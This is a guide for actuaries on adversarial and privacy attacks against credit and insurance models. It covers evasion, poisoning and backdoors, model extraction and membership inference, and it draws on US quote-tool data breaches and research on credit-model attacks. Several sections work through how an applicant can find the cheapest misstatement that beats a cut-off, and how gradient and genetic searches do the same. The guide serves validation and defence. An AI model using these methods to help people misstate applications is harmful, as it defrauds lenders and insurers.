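# Adversarial and privacy attacks on credit and insurance models: a guide for actuaries

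## Credit and insurance models in use, and what an attack on them means

Lenders and insurers use statistical models to decide whom to accept and what to charge. A credit model estimates the probability that an applicant will fail to repay. An insurance tariff estimates the expected cost of claims and converts it into a premium, and a fraud model estimates the probability that an application or claim is false. Each uses data about a person, some of which that person supplies, and returns a number or a decision. An attack is an attempt to make a model return a wrong answer or to extract information its owner meant to keep secret. The attacker may be an applicant who misstates facts on a form, an organised fraud ring, a competitor who wants the tariff, or someone who wants to learn about another person's finances.

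Researchers call the study of these attacks adversarial machine learning, but even a plain regression is vulnerable to most of them. Terminology differs between research communities, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a common vocabulary in its report AI 100-2. The current edition is Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025).

### Three kinds of model

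A credit scorecard is usually built on a logistic regression. The model sets the log of the odds of repayment, ln((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability of default, equal to an intercept plus a sum of coefficients, one for each band the applicant falls into (for example, two to five years with the same employer, or no missed payment in the past twelve months). The lender then rescales the sum into points. Suppose 600 points means odds of 30 to 1, and every further 20 points doubles the odds. An applicant with 592 points has odds of about 23 to 1, or a default probability of 4.2%, and narrowly misses a cut-off of 600. If a longer time with the employer earns 15 more points, changing that one field raises the applicant's score to 607 and lowers the estimated default probability to 2.5%.

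Most insurance tariffs are multiplicative, and a generalised linear model (GLM) with a log link produces that form. The target may be claim frequency, claim severity or pure premium, meaning loss per unit of exposure. *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating* (Goldburd, Khare and colleagues, 2020) gives the model as ln μ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ, where μ is the expected value of the target. Taking exponentials of both sides turns the sum into a product, μ = exp(β₀) × exp(β₁x₁) × … × exp(βₚxₚ). The first factor becomes the base premium and each of the others a relativity, the factor by which one level of a rating variable multiplies the premium. Leaving expenses and profit aside, suppose the base is £400 and the relativities are 1.60 for a young driver, 1.10 for the vehicle group, 1.15 for parking on the street and 0.90 for low mileage. The premium is £728.64. If the driver declares a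 garage instead, with a relativity of 1.00, the premium is £633.60. Changing that answer saves any driver 13%, whatever their other answers are.

A gradient-boosted tree ensemble is a sum of many small decision trees and has no such table of factors. Each tree sorts applicants into a handful of groups by yes-or-no splits, such as whether income is below £28,000 or whether there have been more than two recent credit searches, and assigns a number to each group. The fitting procedure starts from a constant, fits a tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of that tree to the sum, and repeats this some hundreds of times. With a portfolio default rate of 5%, the starting log-odds of default are −2.94. If the first tree gives an applicant's group the value 0.8 and is added at a rate of 0.1, the log-odds rise to −2.86 and the probability to 5.4%. Most small changes to an input leave the finished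 model's score unchanged, but a few cross a split and move it abruptly. Such a model often predicts better than a regression, but because the effect of one field depends on the values of the others, nobody can read from the model how much a given answer on the form changes the score.

### One application, from form to refit

The loan applicant with 592 points first fills in a form stating their income, job, time with the employer, time at the address and the purpose of the loan. The lender may check some of these fields against payslips or bank statements and take others on trust. It then buys a file from a credit bureau, a company that pools repayment records from many lenders. The file lists the applicant's existing debts, missed payments and recent credit searches. Software combines the form and the file into the model's inputs, often as ratios such as debt to income, so one misstated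 field can alter several inputs.

The model returns the score, and a rule turns the score into an action. For example, a lender might refuse applicants who score below 600 and accept those above it, perhaps at an interest rate that falls as the score rises. A refused applicant usually gets an explanation, and in many places the law requires one. It may list the factors that counted most, or it may be a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest input change that would have altered the decision ("with two more years in your present job you would have qualified"). Applicants can use a counterfactual explanation to plan honestly or to work out which field to falsify.

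If the lender accepts the application, it takes a year or two to see whether the loan defaults. That outcome and the inputs the lender recorded then become a row in the data for the next version of the model. If an applicant invented a long employment history and then defaulted, the row links long employment with default. Enough such rows shrink the coefficient on employment length, and honest applicants with long service get fewer points for it. Refused applicants have no loan outcome to record, so each new model is trained mostly on applicants accepted under an earlier one.

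Insurance follows the same process, but the insurer more often responds with a price than a yes or no, a customer can request many quotes before buying, and the outcome is a year of claims, which the policyholder reports.

### Five attacks

The attacks differ in which part of this process the attacker touches and in what the attacker gets for it.

| Attack | What the attacker touches | What the attacker gains | Place in Vassilev and colleagues |
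|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The inputs to a finished model | A chosen answer: acceptance, a lower premium, a false claim passed as genuine | Integrity; NISTAML.022, or .025 for the black-box form |
| Poisoning | The data from which the firm trains or refits | A model that is worse everywhere, or wrong in a chosen place | Availability or integrity; chiefly NISTAML.013, .023 and .024 |
| Model extraction | The model's answers to chosen queries | A working copy of the model | Privacy; NISTAML.031 |
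| Membership inference | The model's answers on a particular person's record | Knowledge of whether that record was in the training data | Privacy; NISTAML.033 |
| Attribute inference | The model's answers, joined to facts already known about a person | An unknown and usually sensitive fact about that person | Privacy; no code of its own |

In June 2025 NIST flagged an error on the page where Vassilev and colleagues' index of codes begins, so anyone quoting the codes in a validation document should check them first.

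Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023), in *Security and Privacy of AI*, write the textbook form of evasion as an optimisation problem, which is to find the smallest change δ to an input x such that the classifier's output on x + δ differs from its output on x, while x + δ remains a valid input. Minimising the change made sense for photographs, where people were not supposed to notice it. On a loan form, the size of a change matters less than how difficult or expensive it is to make and whether the lender will believe it. An applicant can easily add three years to a stated job tenure. Clearing a missed payment from a bureau file takes months or a forged dispute, and no applicant can alter a date of birth that the lender checks against a passport. A mutable feature is an input that an applicant can change or misstate with realistic effort and expense. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro would call an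 evasion attack that uses only mutable features realisable, as opposed to one that can be computed but not carried out.

Poisoning involves two layers of optimisation. The firm chooses the parameters that best fit its data, and the attacker, anticipating this, adds records chosen to make the best fit harmful. The harm may be confined to a few targeted cases, or it may make the model useless to everyone, which Vassilev and colleagues class as an attack on availability. A backdoor is a special case in which the model behaves normally unless an input contains a pattern that the attacker planted. Swiss Re's short note *AI getting hacked* gives a hypothetical example in which a trigger, perhaps introduced by a disgruntled employee, produces an exceptionally high creditworthiness or insurance score.

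Both of these are attacks on integrity, meaning that they make the model do its job wrongly. Privacy attacks can succeed even when every answer the model gives is correct. They include model extraction, although the injured party there is a company with a secret tariff rather than a person. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that traditional security would call this "confidentiality", and that their field has come to use "privacy" for both. They also point out that extraction is often a step towards another attack, because an attacker with a good copy can study it at leisure and then attack the original.

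Membership inference, which means working out whether a person's record was in a model's training data, can reveal sensitive facts about that person. If an insurer fits a model only to people who have claimed for a serious illness, then learning that a neighbour's record was in the data amounts to learning that the neighbour was ill. Attribute inference targets the sensitive fact directly. The NIST glossary defines it as inferring a sensitive attribute of a training record from partial knowledge of that record. Actuaries need a wider definition, because a model can also reveal something about a person who was never in its data, as when a premium quoted for a known name and address reveals a previous claim. A privacy officer will care about both kinds of leak, but the firm can reduce only leaks about people in the training data by limiting what the model retains of individual records.

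### What the attacker can see

How far any of these attacks gets depends on the attacker's access. A white-box attacker knows the system fully, including the training data and the form of the model. A black-box attacker sees only the answers to queries, made through the same interface an ordinary customer uses. Gray-box attackers fall in between, for example someone who knows which variables a scorecard uses but not the points. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, but they defend white-box analysis because it tests a system against the worst case. A lender can face an attacker with close to white-box access, such as a former analyst who kept the points table.

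Black-box access also varies in how much information each response gives the attacker. A lender's decision to accept or refuse gives one bit, so the attacker has to find the boundary by trial and error, whereas an insurance premium quoted to the penny shows how much each change to the application altered the price. The research literature treats these as separate problems, called decision-based and score-based attacks. Recent methods can fool a classifier without inside knowledge, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries, but much of that work concerns images, so the figure is a poor guide to how many quotes an attack on a motor tariff would need. An attacker who cannot make many queries may instead train a surrogate model that imitates the target, work out an attack on the surrogate, and try the result once on the real model.

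Sometimes a firm that buys a model has little more than black-box access to it. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026) reports the fourth survey of financial firms by the Bank and the UK's conduct regulator. Third parties supplied 53% of high-materiality AI systems, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own security assurances, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times's coverage. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and their answers cover all kinds of AI, not just scoring and pricing. Still, a validator who cannot inspect the model's internals can run only the tests that an outsider could run, while the supplier's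 staff may have white-box access to a system that many lenders share.

### Why a holdout sample misses these attacks

Model validation normally uses a holdout sample, a random selection of cases from past business that were not used to fit the model, to compare predictions with outcomes. Suppose a holdout sample contains 10,000 loans, of which 500 defaulted, and the lender's cut-off would have refused 1,300 of the 10,000.

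| | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the case | 350 true positives | 950 false positives |
| Model passes the case | 150 false negatives | 8,550 true negatives |

The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the model flags, here 350 of 500, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it flags, here 950 of 9,500, or 10%. A "positive" is whatever the classifier is meant to detect, such as a default in this table, a fraudulent claim in a fraud model, or a person who was in the training data in a membership attack.

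Moving the cut-off changes both rates together. Plotting one against the other for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. Straight lines from (0%, 0%) to the single point in the table (10%, 70%) and on to (100%, 100%) give an area of 0.80. The Gini coefficient that credit analysts quote is 2 × AUC − 1, which is 0.60 here.

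All of these figures describe cases that arrive at random, but an attacker chooses what to submit. The holdout sample estimates the average loss E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where f(x) is the model's answer on the form x, y is the outcome and ℓ measures the error. Let A(x) be the set of forms that the same applicant could submit with acceptable effort or expense. Under evasion, the relevant loss is E[max ℓ(f(x′), y)], with the maximum taken over every x′ in A(x). Since A(x) includes the honest form, this worst-case loss is never smaller than the ordinary one, and a good estimate of the ordinary loss gives no upper bound on it.

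If 50 of the 350 defaulters in the table whom the model would have caught learn that entering a longer job tenure gets them accepted, the true positive rate in live business falls to 60%. The default rate among accepted loans rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, a third more than the lender priced for. The validation report still shows a true positive rate of 70%, because its sample consists of forms filled in before anyone had found the trick. A more recent sample helps only to the extent that the attack has already begun and the loans have had time to default. Actuaries already know a milder, related problem called anti-selection, the tendency of underpriced risks to buy and overpriced ones to leave. Evasion goes further because customers move themselves into an underpriced tariff cell instead of just buying when their own cell is underpriced. Improving the model's fit does not solve the problem, since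 Vassilev and colleagues report that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do worse on robustness.

Standard metrics reveal only some kinds of poisoning. Indiscriminate poisoning usually causes a large fall in accuracy or AUC, but targeted poisoning and backdoors affect so few cases that these metrics hardly change. Scores will also be too high if the firm draws its holdout sample from the same corrupted data, because predictions that match the false records count as correct.

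Predictive accuracy does not measure how well a model resists privacy attacks, and even a tariff with no error can be copied. A test that runs an attack on the model can also mislead if one reads only its AUC. Suppose a membership attack identifies 5% of the people in the training data with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. Its AUC is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, barely above the 0.5 of random guessing, although the attack exposes one in twenty of the people in the data. Privacy testers therefore look at the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which is the share of real members that an attack identifies while wrongly flagging very few people who were never in the data.

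## Mapping where a deployed model is exposed

The first task is to list every way someone outside the firm's modelling team can get an answer from the model. For a motor tariff, these usually include the insurer's own quote page, comparison sites, a broker portal, the interfaces that partners such as car dealers use to request prices automatically, and any vendor that hosts or supplies the model. Lenders have similar routes, and often an eligibility checker that gives an indication before the full application. A fraud model also reveals information, even though nobody asks it for a score, because a claimant whom the insurer pays without questions learns something about how the model works.

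For each route, the actuary then records what the system returns. The reliable way to do this is to submit a test application, using the details of a colleague who has agreed to it, and save the full response: the screen, the data the server sends to the browser, and any documents and emails. The tester then crosses out everything they entered. Only a price or decision, the reasons for it and some standard wording should remain. If there is anything else, a stranger could collect that information too.

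The actuary should also list the model's inputs, noting which ones the firm checks before it answers, which it checks later and which it never checks. An insurer may verify a driving licence before issuing a policy but look into overnight parking only after a claim, and applicants can misstate such a field at little risk. Finally, the actuary estimates who would gain from abusing each route, how much they would gain and what it would cost the firm. These estimates should cover more than customers and competitors, because the thieves in the best-documented attacks on insurers' quote tools wanted neither cheap insurance nor the tariff.

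### The attacks on American quote tools

In late 2020 and 2021, thieves used the online quote tools of American car insurers to collect driver's licence numbers. The tools pre-filled the form with personal data the insurers had bought from brokers, so that customers would not have to look up every detail. According to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures $14.2 Million from Car Insurance Companies* (2025), a visitor who entered little more than a name and date of birth could obtain that person's licence number and similar information about other drivers in the household. The thieves used some of the numbers to file false claims for unemployment benefit during the pandemic.

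The attacks on GEICO began in November 2020. Thieves first took driver's license numbers from the back end of its public website. A web page can hide a number on the screen while the server still sends it in full to the browser, where anyone with basic technical knowledge can read it. After GEICO fixed the website, the thieves turned to its agents' separate quoting tool and stole the data of most of the roughly 116,000 affected New Yorkers there, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Fines GEICO $9.75M, Travelers $1.5M Over Auto Insurance Cyber Breaches* (2024). The cybersecurity news site The Record reported that thieves also got numbers through GEICO's application programming interface (API), which other software uses to exchange data with its systems. Some bought policies and filed fraudulent claims to get the numbers.

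Travelers had more warning. The New York State Department of Financial Services wrote to the firms it supervises on 16 February and 30 March 2021 about the attacks, according to its *Superintendent Harris Secures More Than $19 Million from Auto Insurance Companies* (2025). In April thieves used compromised passwords to enter Travelers' portal for independent agents. The portal did not require a second proof of identity, and its users could generate reports containing full licence numbers. Travelers did not notice for more than seven months, until a supplier of pre-fill data alerted it. The breach affected about 4,000 New Yorkers.

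Root, which did not sell insurance in New York, printed the full licence number in a PDF at the end of its online quote process, according to Insurance Journal's *Auto Insurer Root to Pay New York $975K Over Data Breach* (2025). O'Reilly's legal note on the case describes a bot that entered publicly available names and addresses and collected the numbers of 72,852 people, 44,449 of them New Yorkers. Root had no rate limit, no monitoring and no check on who was making requests, according to Digital Policy Alert's *New York State Attorney General reached settlement with Root over data breach*. The company paid $975,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Noblr, which did not sell in New York either, paid $500,000 over the data of 80,000 residents. InsuranceNewsNet's *NY Attorney General secures $500K against insurance company for data breach* notes that Noblr's tool accepted New York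 residents' details although the company could not insure them.

The October 2025 settlements covered eight more insurers and over 825,000 New Yorkers. Thieves attacked several of the insurers more than once. They hit Farmers three times, and after the first attack the company missed similar weaknesses in other tools, which the thieves also exploited. At Liberty Mutual they hit three quote tools. American Family and its affiliate Midvale exposed most of their records by mistake when they moved from one security system to another without first listing the data they had to protect. Hagerty saw unusual traffic but did not immediately recognise it as an attack on personal data. At Infinity, thieves took the data of about 65,000 people through the consumer tool and about 180,000 through two password-protected tools for agents. Infinity's and GEICO's experiences are good reasons to test the broker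 portal as thoroughly as the public page.

Adding GEICO, Travelers, Root and Noblr to the eight brings the total to about 1.07 million New Yorkers, although people whose data leaked from several insurers are counted more than once. The state sued another group of insurers, including Allstate, in March 2025. Orrick's *New York attorney general files complaint over insurance data breaches* (2025) summarises the allegations, which concern more than 165,000 people. The companies allegedly designed tools to display licence numbers in plain text.

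The same weakness reappeared years after the regulator's letters. In September 2026 a federal court approved a $10.5 million class settlement by the digital insurer Lemonade, covering up to 190,644 drivers nationwide. Simpson (2026), in *Lemonade $10.5 Million Settlement Over License Number Data Breach Approved*, reports that, according to the complaints, Lemonade's pre-fill feature exposed licence numbers from April 2023 to September 2024, and that the company discovered the flaw only in March 2025.

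### Two sets of penalties for the same breaches

The Record's *New York secures $14 million in fines from 8 car insurance companies* puts the October 2025 settlements at $14.2 million, while Bloomberg Law's *NY Fines Auto Insurance Companies $19 Million Over Data Breaches* (2025) puts them at $19 million. Two authorities investigated the breaches together and imposed separate penalties on the same day, so the two amounts are cumulative.

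| Insurer | New Yorkers affected (approx.) | Attorney General, $m | Financial Services, $m | Both, $m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Family and Midvale | 200,000 | 2.800 | 2.000 | 4.800 |
| Liberty Mutual | 50,000 | 2.000 | 2.700 | 4.700 |
| State Auto | 100,000 | 2.000 | 2.500 | 4.500 |
| Infinity | 245,000 | 2.000 | 2.250 | 4.250 |
| Farmers | 45,000 | 1.300 | 2.775 | 4.075 |
| Metromile | 90,000 | 2.000 | 2.050 | 4.050 |
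| The Hartford | 30,000 | 0.815 | 3.000 | 3.815 |
| Hagerty | 66,000 | 1.300 | 1.850 | 3.150 |
| Total | 826,000 | 14.215 | 19.125 | 33.340 |

Neither authority's announcement gives the combined total of $33.3 million, but the Attorney General's running total confirms that the two sums do not overlap. According to the joint announcement on GEICO and Travelers, which Dissent (2024) reproduced in *Attorney General James and DFS Superintendent Harris Secure $11.3 Million*, GEICO's penalties were $4.75 million to the Attorney General and $5 million to the Department, and Travelers' were $0.35 million and $1.2 million respectively. Adding the Attorney General's shares to the Root and Noblr penalties and the $14.215 million gives $20.79 million, the total that her office announced for all its car insurance settlements. Orrick's *New York secures over $19 million in settlements from auto insurers*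 (2025) attributes $19 million to both authorities together, but its range for individual penalties, $1.85 million to $3 million, matches only the Department's.

The eight insurers' penalties averaged about $40 per New Yorker affected. Noblr paid about $6 per person and Travelers almost $390, so the number of records does not reliably predict an individual fine. The penalties exclude legal fees, repairs and credit monitoring.

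### The leak was outside the rating model

A visitor enters x, a name and date of birth. The quoting system uses x to look up a fuller record z, which includes the licence number, and the rating model f calculates a premium f(z). The visitor should receive only f(z), but these systems also returned part of z. The leak did not depend on f, so thieves would have collected the same licence numbers even if an insurer had charged every driver a flat $500.

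No test of the model alone could therefore have found the problem. A validator could have fed thousands of altered records into f, tried to copy it and tried to work out who was in its training data, and f might have passed every test while the website disclosed licence numbers. The incident fits none of the five attacks defined in this guide, because nobody manipulated, copied or corrupted a model, or inferred anything from its answers. The test application described earlier would have exposed Root's flaw on the first attempt, because the PDF contained a licence number that the tester had not typed.

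Even if the licence number is masked, the premium can still reveal something about a person, and someone can still use many premiums to reconstruct the tariff. The breaches are relevant to reconstruction. If each quote returned one licence number, the bot in the Root breach completed tens of thousands of quotes, and a competitor gathering prices could have done the same. Limits on the number of requests protect both the data around the model and the model itself, and they belong on the map next to each route.

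### AI agents that request quotes

Until recently, a large number of automated quote requests probably came from a comparison site, a scraper or a thief. In 2026, ordinary customers also began using software to request quotes. In June, *Why insurers are flocking to ChatGPT to win customers* (Rosanes, 2026) described a sales channel that had barely existed in January and was already attracting insurers in the United States and Europe. In August, the American comparison site Insurify added personalised real-time quotes to its ChatGPT plugin (Insurify, 2026). The same month, Plymouth Rock began offering home insurance quotes through ChatGPT (Simpson, 2026, *Plymouth Rock Launches ChatGPT for Home Insurance Quotes*).

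Companies have disagreed about whether to allow AI agents they did not invite. On 23 September Insurify blocked Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, saying that it extracted insurers' prices but left out the limits, deductibles and eligibility conditions that went with them (Hemenway, 2026, *Online Insurance Marketplace Insurify Blocks Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse*). A week later the home insurer Kin (2026) announced that Muse was welcome on its site, and noted that some insurers and marketplaces were moving to block such agents. In October Kin (2026) adopted WebMCP, which lets a website offer its functions directly to an agent, so the agent does not have to navigate pages built for people. ChatGPT can now retrieve a Kin quote with fewer questions, according to Beinsure's *Insurtech Kin enables WebMCP to let ChatGPT shop for home insurance quotes* (2026).

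By December, Insurify and its competitor The Zebra had opened their marketplaces to personal AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026). Another company, Buddy, had an early-access programme that let agents get a quote, buy the policy and pay for it.

These companies' announcements don't give a cost per query, but a rough calculation shows whose costs fall. Suppose a person spends ten minutes getting a quote, and that time is worth £2. Suppose also that a script costs £100 to write and check, then 1p per quote, while an agent costs nothing to set up and 20p per quote.

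| Number of quotes | By hand | Script | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | £40 | £100.20 | £4 |
| 5,000 | £10,000 | £150 | £1,000 |

On these assumptions, the agent is cheaper than the script up to about 526 quotes. Organised thieves gain little from this because they already had bots in 2021. A single applicant who wants to try 20 versions of a form gains more, perhaps by finding a saving like the £95 the young driver in the earlier example got by declaring a garage. An insurer that offers a channel for agents may reduce the cost further by asking fewer questions, or raise it by requiring registration and limiting use.

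Agents also make abuse harder to spot. The Attorney General criticised State Auto for lacking tools to detect excessive requests from one user, or requests by one user from several internet addresses. If an AI company sends requests for thousands of customers from a few of its own addresses, such tools will flag honest traffic too. Counting requests per user still helps against theft of personal data, where one party asks about many people. To catch an applicant who is trying out answers, the insurer should also count the different versions of the form it receives for the same person or vehicle.

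Agent channels can also bring back pre-filling. The broker Coverage Cat's *AI Insurance Search and Agent API* describes an interface that lets AI agents shop for insurance and includes a pre-fill tool for umbrella policies, which provide extra liability cover. The tool's presence does not imply a leak, but an insurer should send a test application through any such channel before its products appear there. The 2026 reports describe agents shopping for insurance, but none describes an attack on a tariff through an agent.

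### A completed exposure table

The table below covers an imaginary group with 200,000 motor policies at an average premium of £500, 100,000 personal loans a year and 20,000 motor claims a year. All the amounts are assumptions. The £30 per leaked record is roughly in line with the penalties imposed on the eight New York insurers. The loan losses are scaled up from the earlier example, in which 50 extra defaulters in 10,000 loans got past the cut-off.

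Each threat gets a score from 1 to 3 on three scales:

- **Money:** 3 for a loss of £1 million or more, 2 for £250,000 to £1 million, and 1 for less.
- **Access:** 3 if a public page is enough, 2 if the attacker needs a policy, a login or someone's private details, and 1 if they need inside knowledge.
- **Evidence:** 3 if a regulator or court has documented such attacks, 2 if the press has reported them or the firm's own files contain cases, and 1 if the firm has no case on record.

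| Threat and who gains | Route and what it returns | Unchecked input or access needed | Loss to the firm | Money × access × evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor tariff: identity thieves collect pre-filled data | Web quote or broker portal: price and licence number | A name and address | 100,000 records × £30 = £3m, once | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 |
| Credit score: applicants likely to default obtain loans | Web application: decision and reasons | Time with employer | 500 defaults × £3,000 = £1.5m a year | 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 |
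| Motor tariff: drivers underpay | Comparison site: exact price | Overnight parking | 10,000 policies × £65 = £650,000 a year | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 |
| Motor tariff: a competitor copies it | Comparison site or agent channel: exact price | Invented drivers, many quotes | 4,000 lost policies × £50 margin = £200,000 a year | 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Fraud model: a ring learns which claims pass | Claims portal: payment or further questions | A policy and an invented accident | 100 claims × £3,000 = £300,000 a year | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 |
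| Fraud model: a ring buys the rules from an insider | Vendor: thresholds and weights | A contact at the vendor | 500 claims × £3,000 = £1.5m a year | 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 |
| Credit score: someone learns about a former partner's finances | Eligibility checker: indicative offer | The partner's date of birth and past addresses | 500 people × £200 compensation = £100,000 a year | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |

The evidence scores involve judgement. The imaginary group has found misstated jobs and parking in its own files, so those threats score 2. Tariff copying also scores 2 because Insurify complained publicly about software extracting insurers' prices, although Muse was collecting them for shoppers, not to rebuild a tariff. GEICO's attackers filed false claims to obtain licence numbers. This shows that criminals will buy a policy to get past the quote page, but it gives little evidence of whether they study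 fraud models.

The product of the scores only sets the order of the work. If the group expects a breach of its quote tool once in 20 years, the expected loss is £150,000 a year, well below the £650,000 it loses on misstated parking. The quote tool still deserves attention first, because one test application per route is enough to find that kind of leak. The insider threat scores low mainly because the group knows of no case. If a court documented one, the score would rise from 3 to 9, above tariff copying.

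The group should repeat the exercise whenever it adds a route, buys new data for pre-filling or changes the systems around the model. American Family and Midvale's records became exposed during a change of security system, which a validator looking only for tariff changes would have had no reason to review.

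## Testing whether applicants can manipulate the inputs

An applicant who wants a different answer from a finished model looks for the cheapest change to the form that will produce it. Write x for the honest form, x′ for the form the applicant submits, c(x, x′) for the cost of getting from one to the other, p for the model's estimate of the default probability and t for the lender's cut-off. The evasion problem is to

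minimise c(x, x′) subject to p(x′) < t,

with two further conditions. The submitted form must match the honest one in every field the applicant cannot alter, and it must describe someone who could exist and whom the lender would believe. A tester solves this problem for a sample of refused applicants, then reports how many of them could get in, at what cost, and how much expected loss that would hide from the lender.

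Insurance pricing usually has no cut-off, so the applicant wants the lowest premium. In a multiplicative tariff without interactions, the applicant can find it without searching, by choosing the answer with the lowest relativity in each field they can change. The young driver who declared a garage did this in one step. Finding the best answers takes more work with credit scores and tree-based models.

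### The cheapest lie on a small scorecard

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated default probability is 12% or more, and uses this scorecard:

log-odds of default = −2.5 − 0.02 × income (£000) + 0.03 × debt-to-income ratio (%) + 0.8 if the purpose is business

An applicant earns £30,000, has a ratio of 30% and wants £10,000 for a business. The log-odds are −2.5 − 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.8 = −1.4, a default probability of 19.8%, and the lender refuses. A probability of 12% corresponds to log-odds of −1.99, so the applicant has to lower the log-odds by 0.59. Saying that the loan is for home repairs lowers them by 0.8 and brings the probability down to 10.0%. To reach 12% by changing only the income, the applicant would have to claim about £59,600, almost double the true figure, and a payslip would show that the claim was false.

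If the lender loses 60% of the balance when a loan defaults, it now expects to lose £599 on this loan. Based on the applicant's real circumstances, it should expect to lose £1,187, so the lie lowers the estimate by about £588.

The coefficients also show that any business borrower with a true probability between 12% and 23.3% would be accepted after misstating the purpose. At the top of that range, the misstatement hides £677. An actuary can work this out on paper for each field in a scorecard before running any software.

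A field can be easy to misstate but of little use to an attacker. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, examined the widely studied loan records published by Lending Club, an American online lender. They found that 18.4% of borrowers with ten or more years in employment failed to repay, against 20.7% of those with less than one year. The difference is small, so inventing a long career would have gained an applicant almost nothing on those loans. The researchers dropped the field from their models.

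### Gradient attacks

When a model has many inputs, a tester can use the gradient of the score to choose systematically which ones to change. The gradient lists the rate at which the score changes as each input changes. In a logistic regression, the gradient of the log-odds is the list of coefficients. In a neural network, the gradient differs from one applicant to the next, and software computes it from the model's internals, so attacks that use it are white-box attacks.

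The simplest of these attacks, the fast gradient sign method, scales every input from 0 to 1 and moves each by the same small amount in whichever direction helps the attacker. Suppose the scale for income covers £0 to £200,000 and the scale for the ratio covers 0% to 100%. A step of 0.1 raises the applicant's income to £50,000, cuts the ratio to 20% and changes the business indicator from 1 to 0.9. The log-odds fall to −2.18 and the probability to 10.2%, so the attack appears to have worked.

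But nobody could submit this form. It has to say either that the loan is for a business or that it isn't, with nothing in between. The debts also no longer match the credit bureau's file. The applicant's true ratio of 30% on an income of £30,000 came from debts of £9,000, but the form's 20% of £50,000 implies debts of £10,000.

Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and moves the result back whenever it gets too far from the original. DeepFool moves toward the nearest point on the decision boundary. Both find better solutions than a single step does, but neither includes a check that the resulting applicant could exist.

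Niewzwaag and colleagues ran all three attacks on 396,030 Lending Club loans, changing only fields an applicant could plausibly influence, such as income, the debt ratio and card balances. The AUC of their logistic regression fell from 0.904 to 0.862 under the first two attacks and to 0.870 under DeepFool. The AUC of a neural network and a transformer, a newer type of network, fell by about as much. In a preliminary run where every field could be changed, changes of the same size lowered the AUC to 0.78 and 0.74, so a large part of that drop came from fields that no applicant controls.

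The AUC is a poor summary of this kind of attack. In a logistic regression, one fixed step lowers every applicant's log-odds by the same amount. If everyone cheated equally, the ranking, and therefore the AUC, would not change, but more bad loans would fall below the cut-off for refusal. The number of refusals is closer to what a lender cares about. Under attack, the logistic regression predicted 15,947 defaults instead of 17,232, a fall of 7.5%.

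The size of the step is another weak point. A tenth of the range could be a large change in income, because the largest income in the raw data was $8.7 million. The researchers removed implausible values before scaling, so the step's size in dollars depends on the cutoff they used.

### Search methods for tree models

Gradients are useless for attacking a boosted tree ensemble or a random forest (many decision trees that vote). The score changes only when an input crosses a split, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and attackers have to search for input changes that move the score.

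One early method goes through each tree and flips the conditions at its nodes until the outcome changes. Another runs a gradient attack on a surrogate neural network. A third translates the trees into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, which is exact but slow. *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) tried a solver on a public home-equity credit dataset with simple rules about which applicants were valid. After 20 hours, the solver had not produced a valid applicant.

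Their own method, a genetic algorithm, starts from a refused request and creates 40 random variants that differ only in the mutable fields. It then compares variants in pairs, keeps the one with the lower risk score from each pair, mixes the kept variants' values to make new ones, alters a few values at random and repeats. Because it selects variants by risk score, the method needs the model's probabilities but no access to its internals.

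*Boundary on the Table* (2025) describes an attack for attackers who see only the model's decision. The attack ranks the inputs by their influence on that decision and concentrates on the most influential ones. Its success rates against credit-card approval models ranged from about 96% to 100%. The 100% rate was against a model that had been right in only 53% of cases before the attack, so it is weak evidence of the attack's strength.

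### A bank's overdraft model

Ghamizi and colleagues tested a system that the bank BGL BNP Paribas built in Luxembourg to decide whether customers may overdraw their accounts. The system had processed more than 400,000 requests over 30 months. Its model was a random forest of 500 trees with 46 inputs and a test AUC of 0.88. Bank staff reviewed requests the model refused, but approved requests went through automatically, so an attacker who won approval faced no human check before the money left.

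The researchers assumed that 16 inputs could be changed and listed the rules that a real request satisfies. The inputs are confidential, but the researchers gave equivalents. In those equivalents, the amount must exceed the account balance, a risk grade must be a whole number from 1 to 10, and a debt rate must equal monthly repayments divided by monthly income.

They first tried three established attacks: the tree-flipping method, projected gradient descent and Carlini–Wagner, which looks for the smallest change that works. They ran the last two, which use gradients, against a surrogate of the forest.

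| Attack | Changed the model's decision | Did so with a possible request |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-flipping | 74.9% | 0% |
| Projected gradient descent | 17.3% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 80.0% | 0% |
| Genetic search | 27.1% | 17.2% |

The first three attacks produced only impossible applicants. A validator who read only the middle column would have reported that the model was badly vulnerable, while one who saw that the applicants were impossible and stopped testing would have reported that it was safe. Patching the old methods didn't help much. A version of tree-flipping that tried to respect the rules still produced no request that was both valid and approved.

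The genetic search started from 4,000 requests that the model had correctly refused. For 8.45% of them, it found at least one valid request that the model approved for more than 1,000 currency units, the smallest amount the researchers considered relevant. It found over 13,000 such requests in total, because one starting point often led to several.

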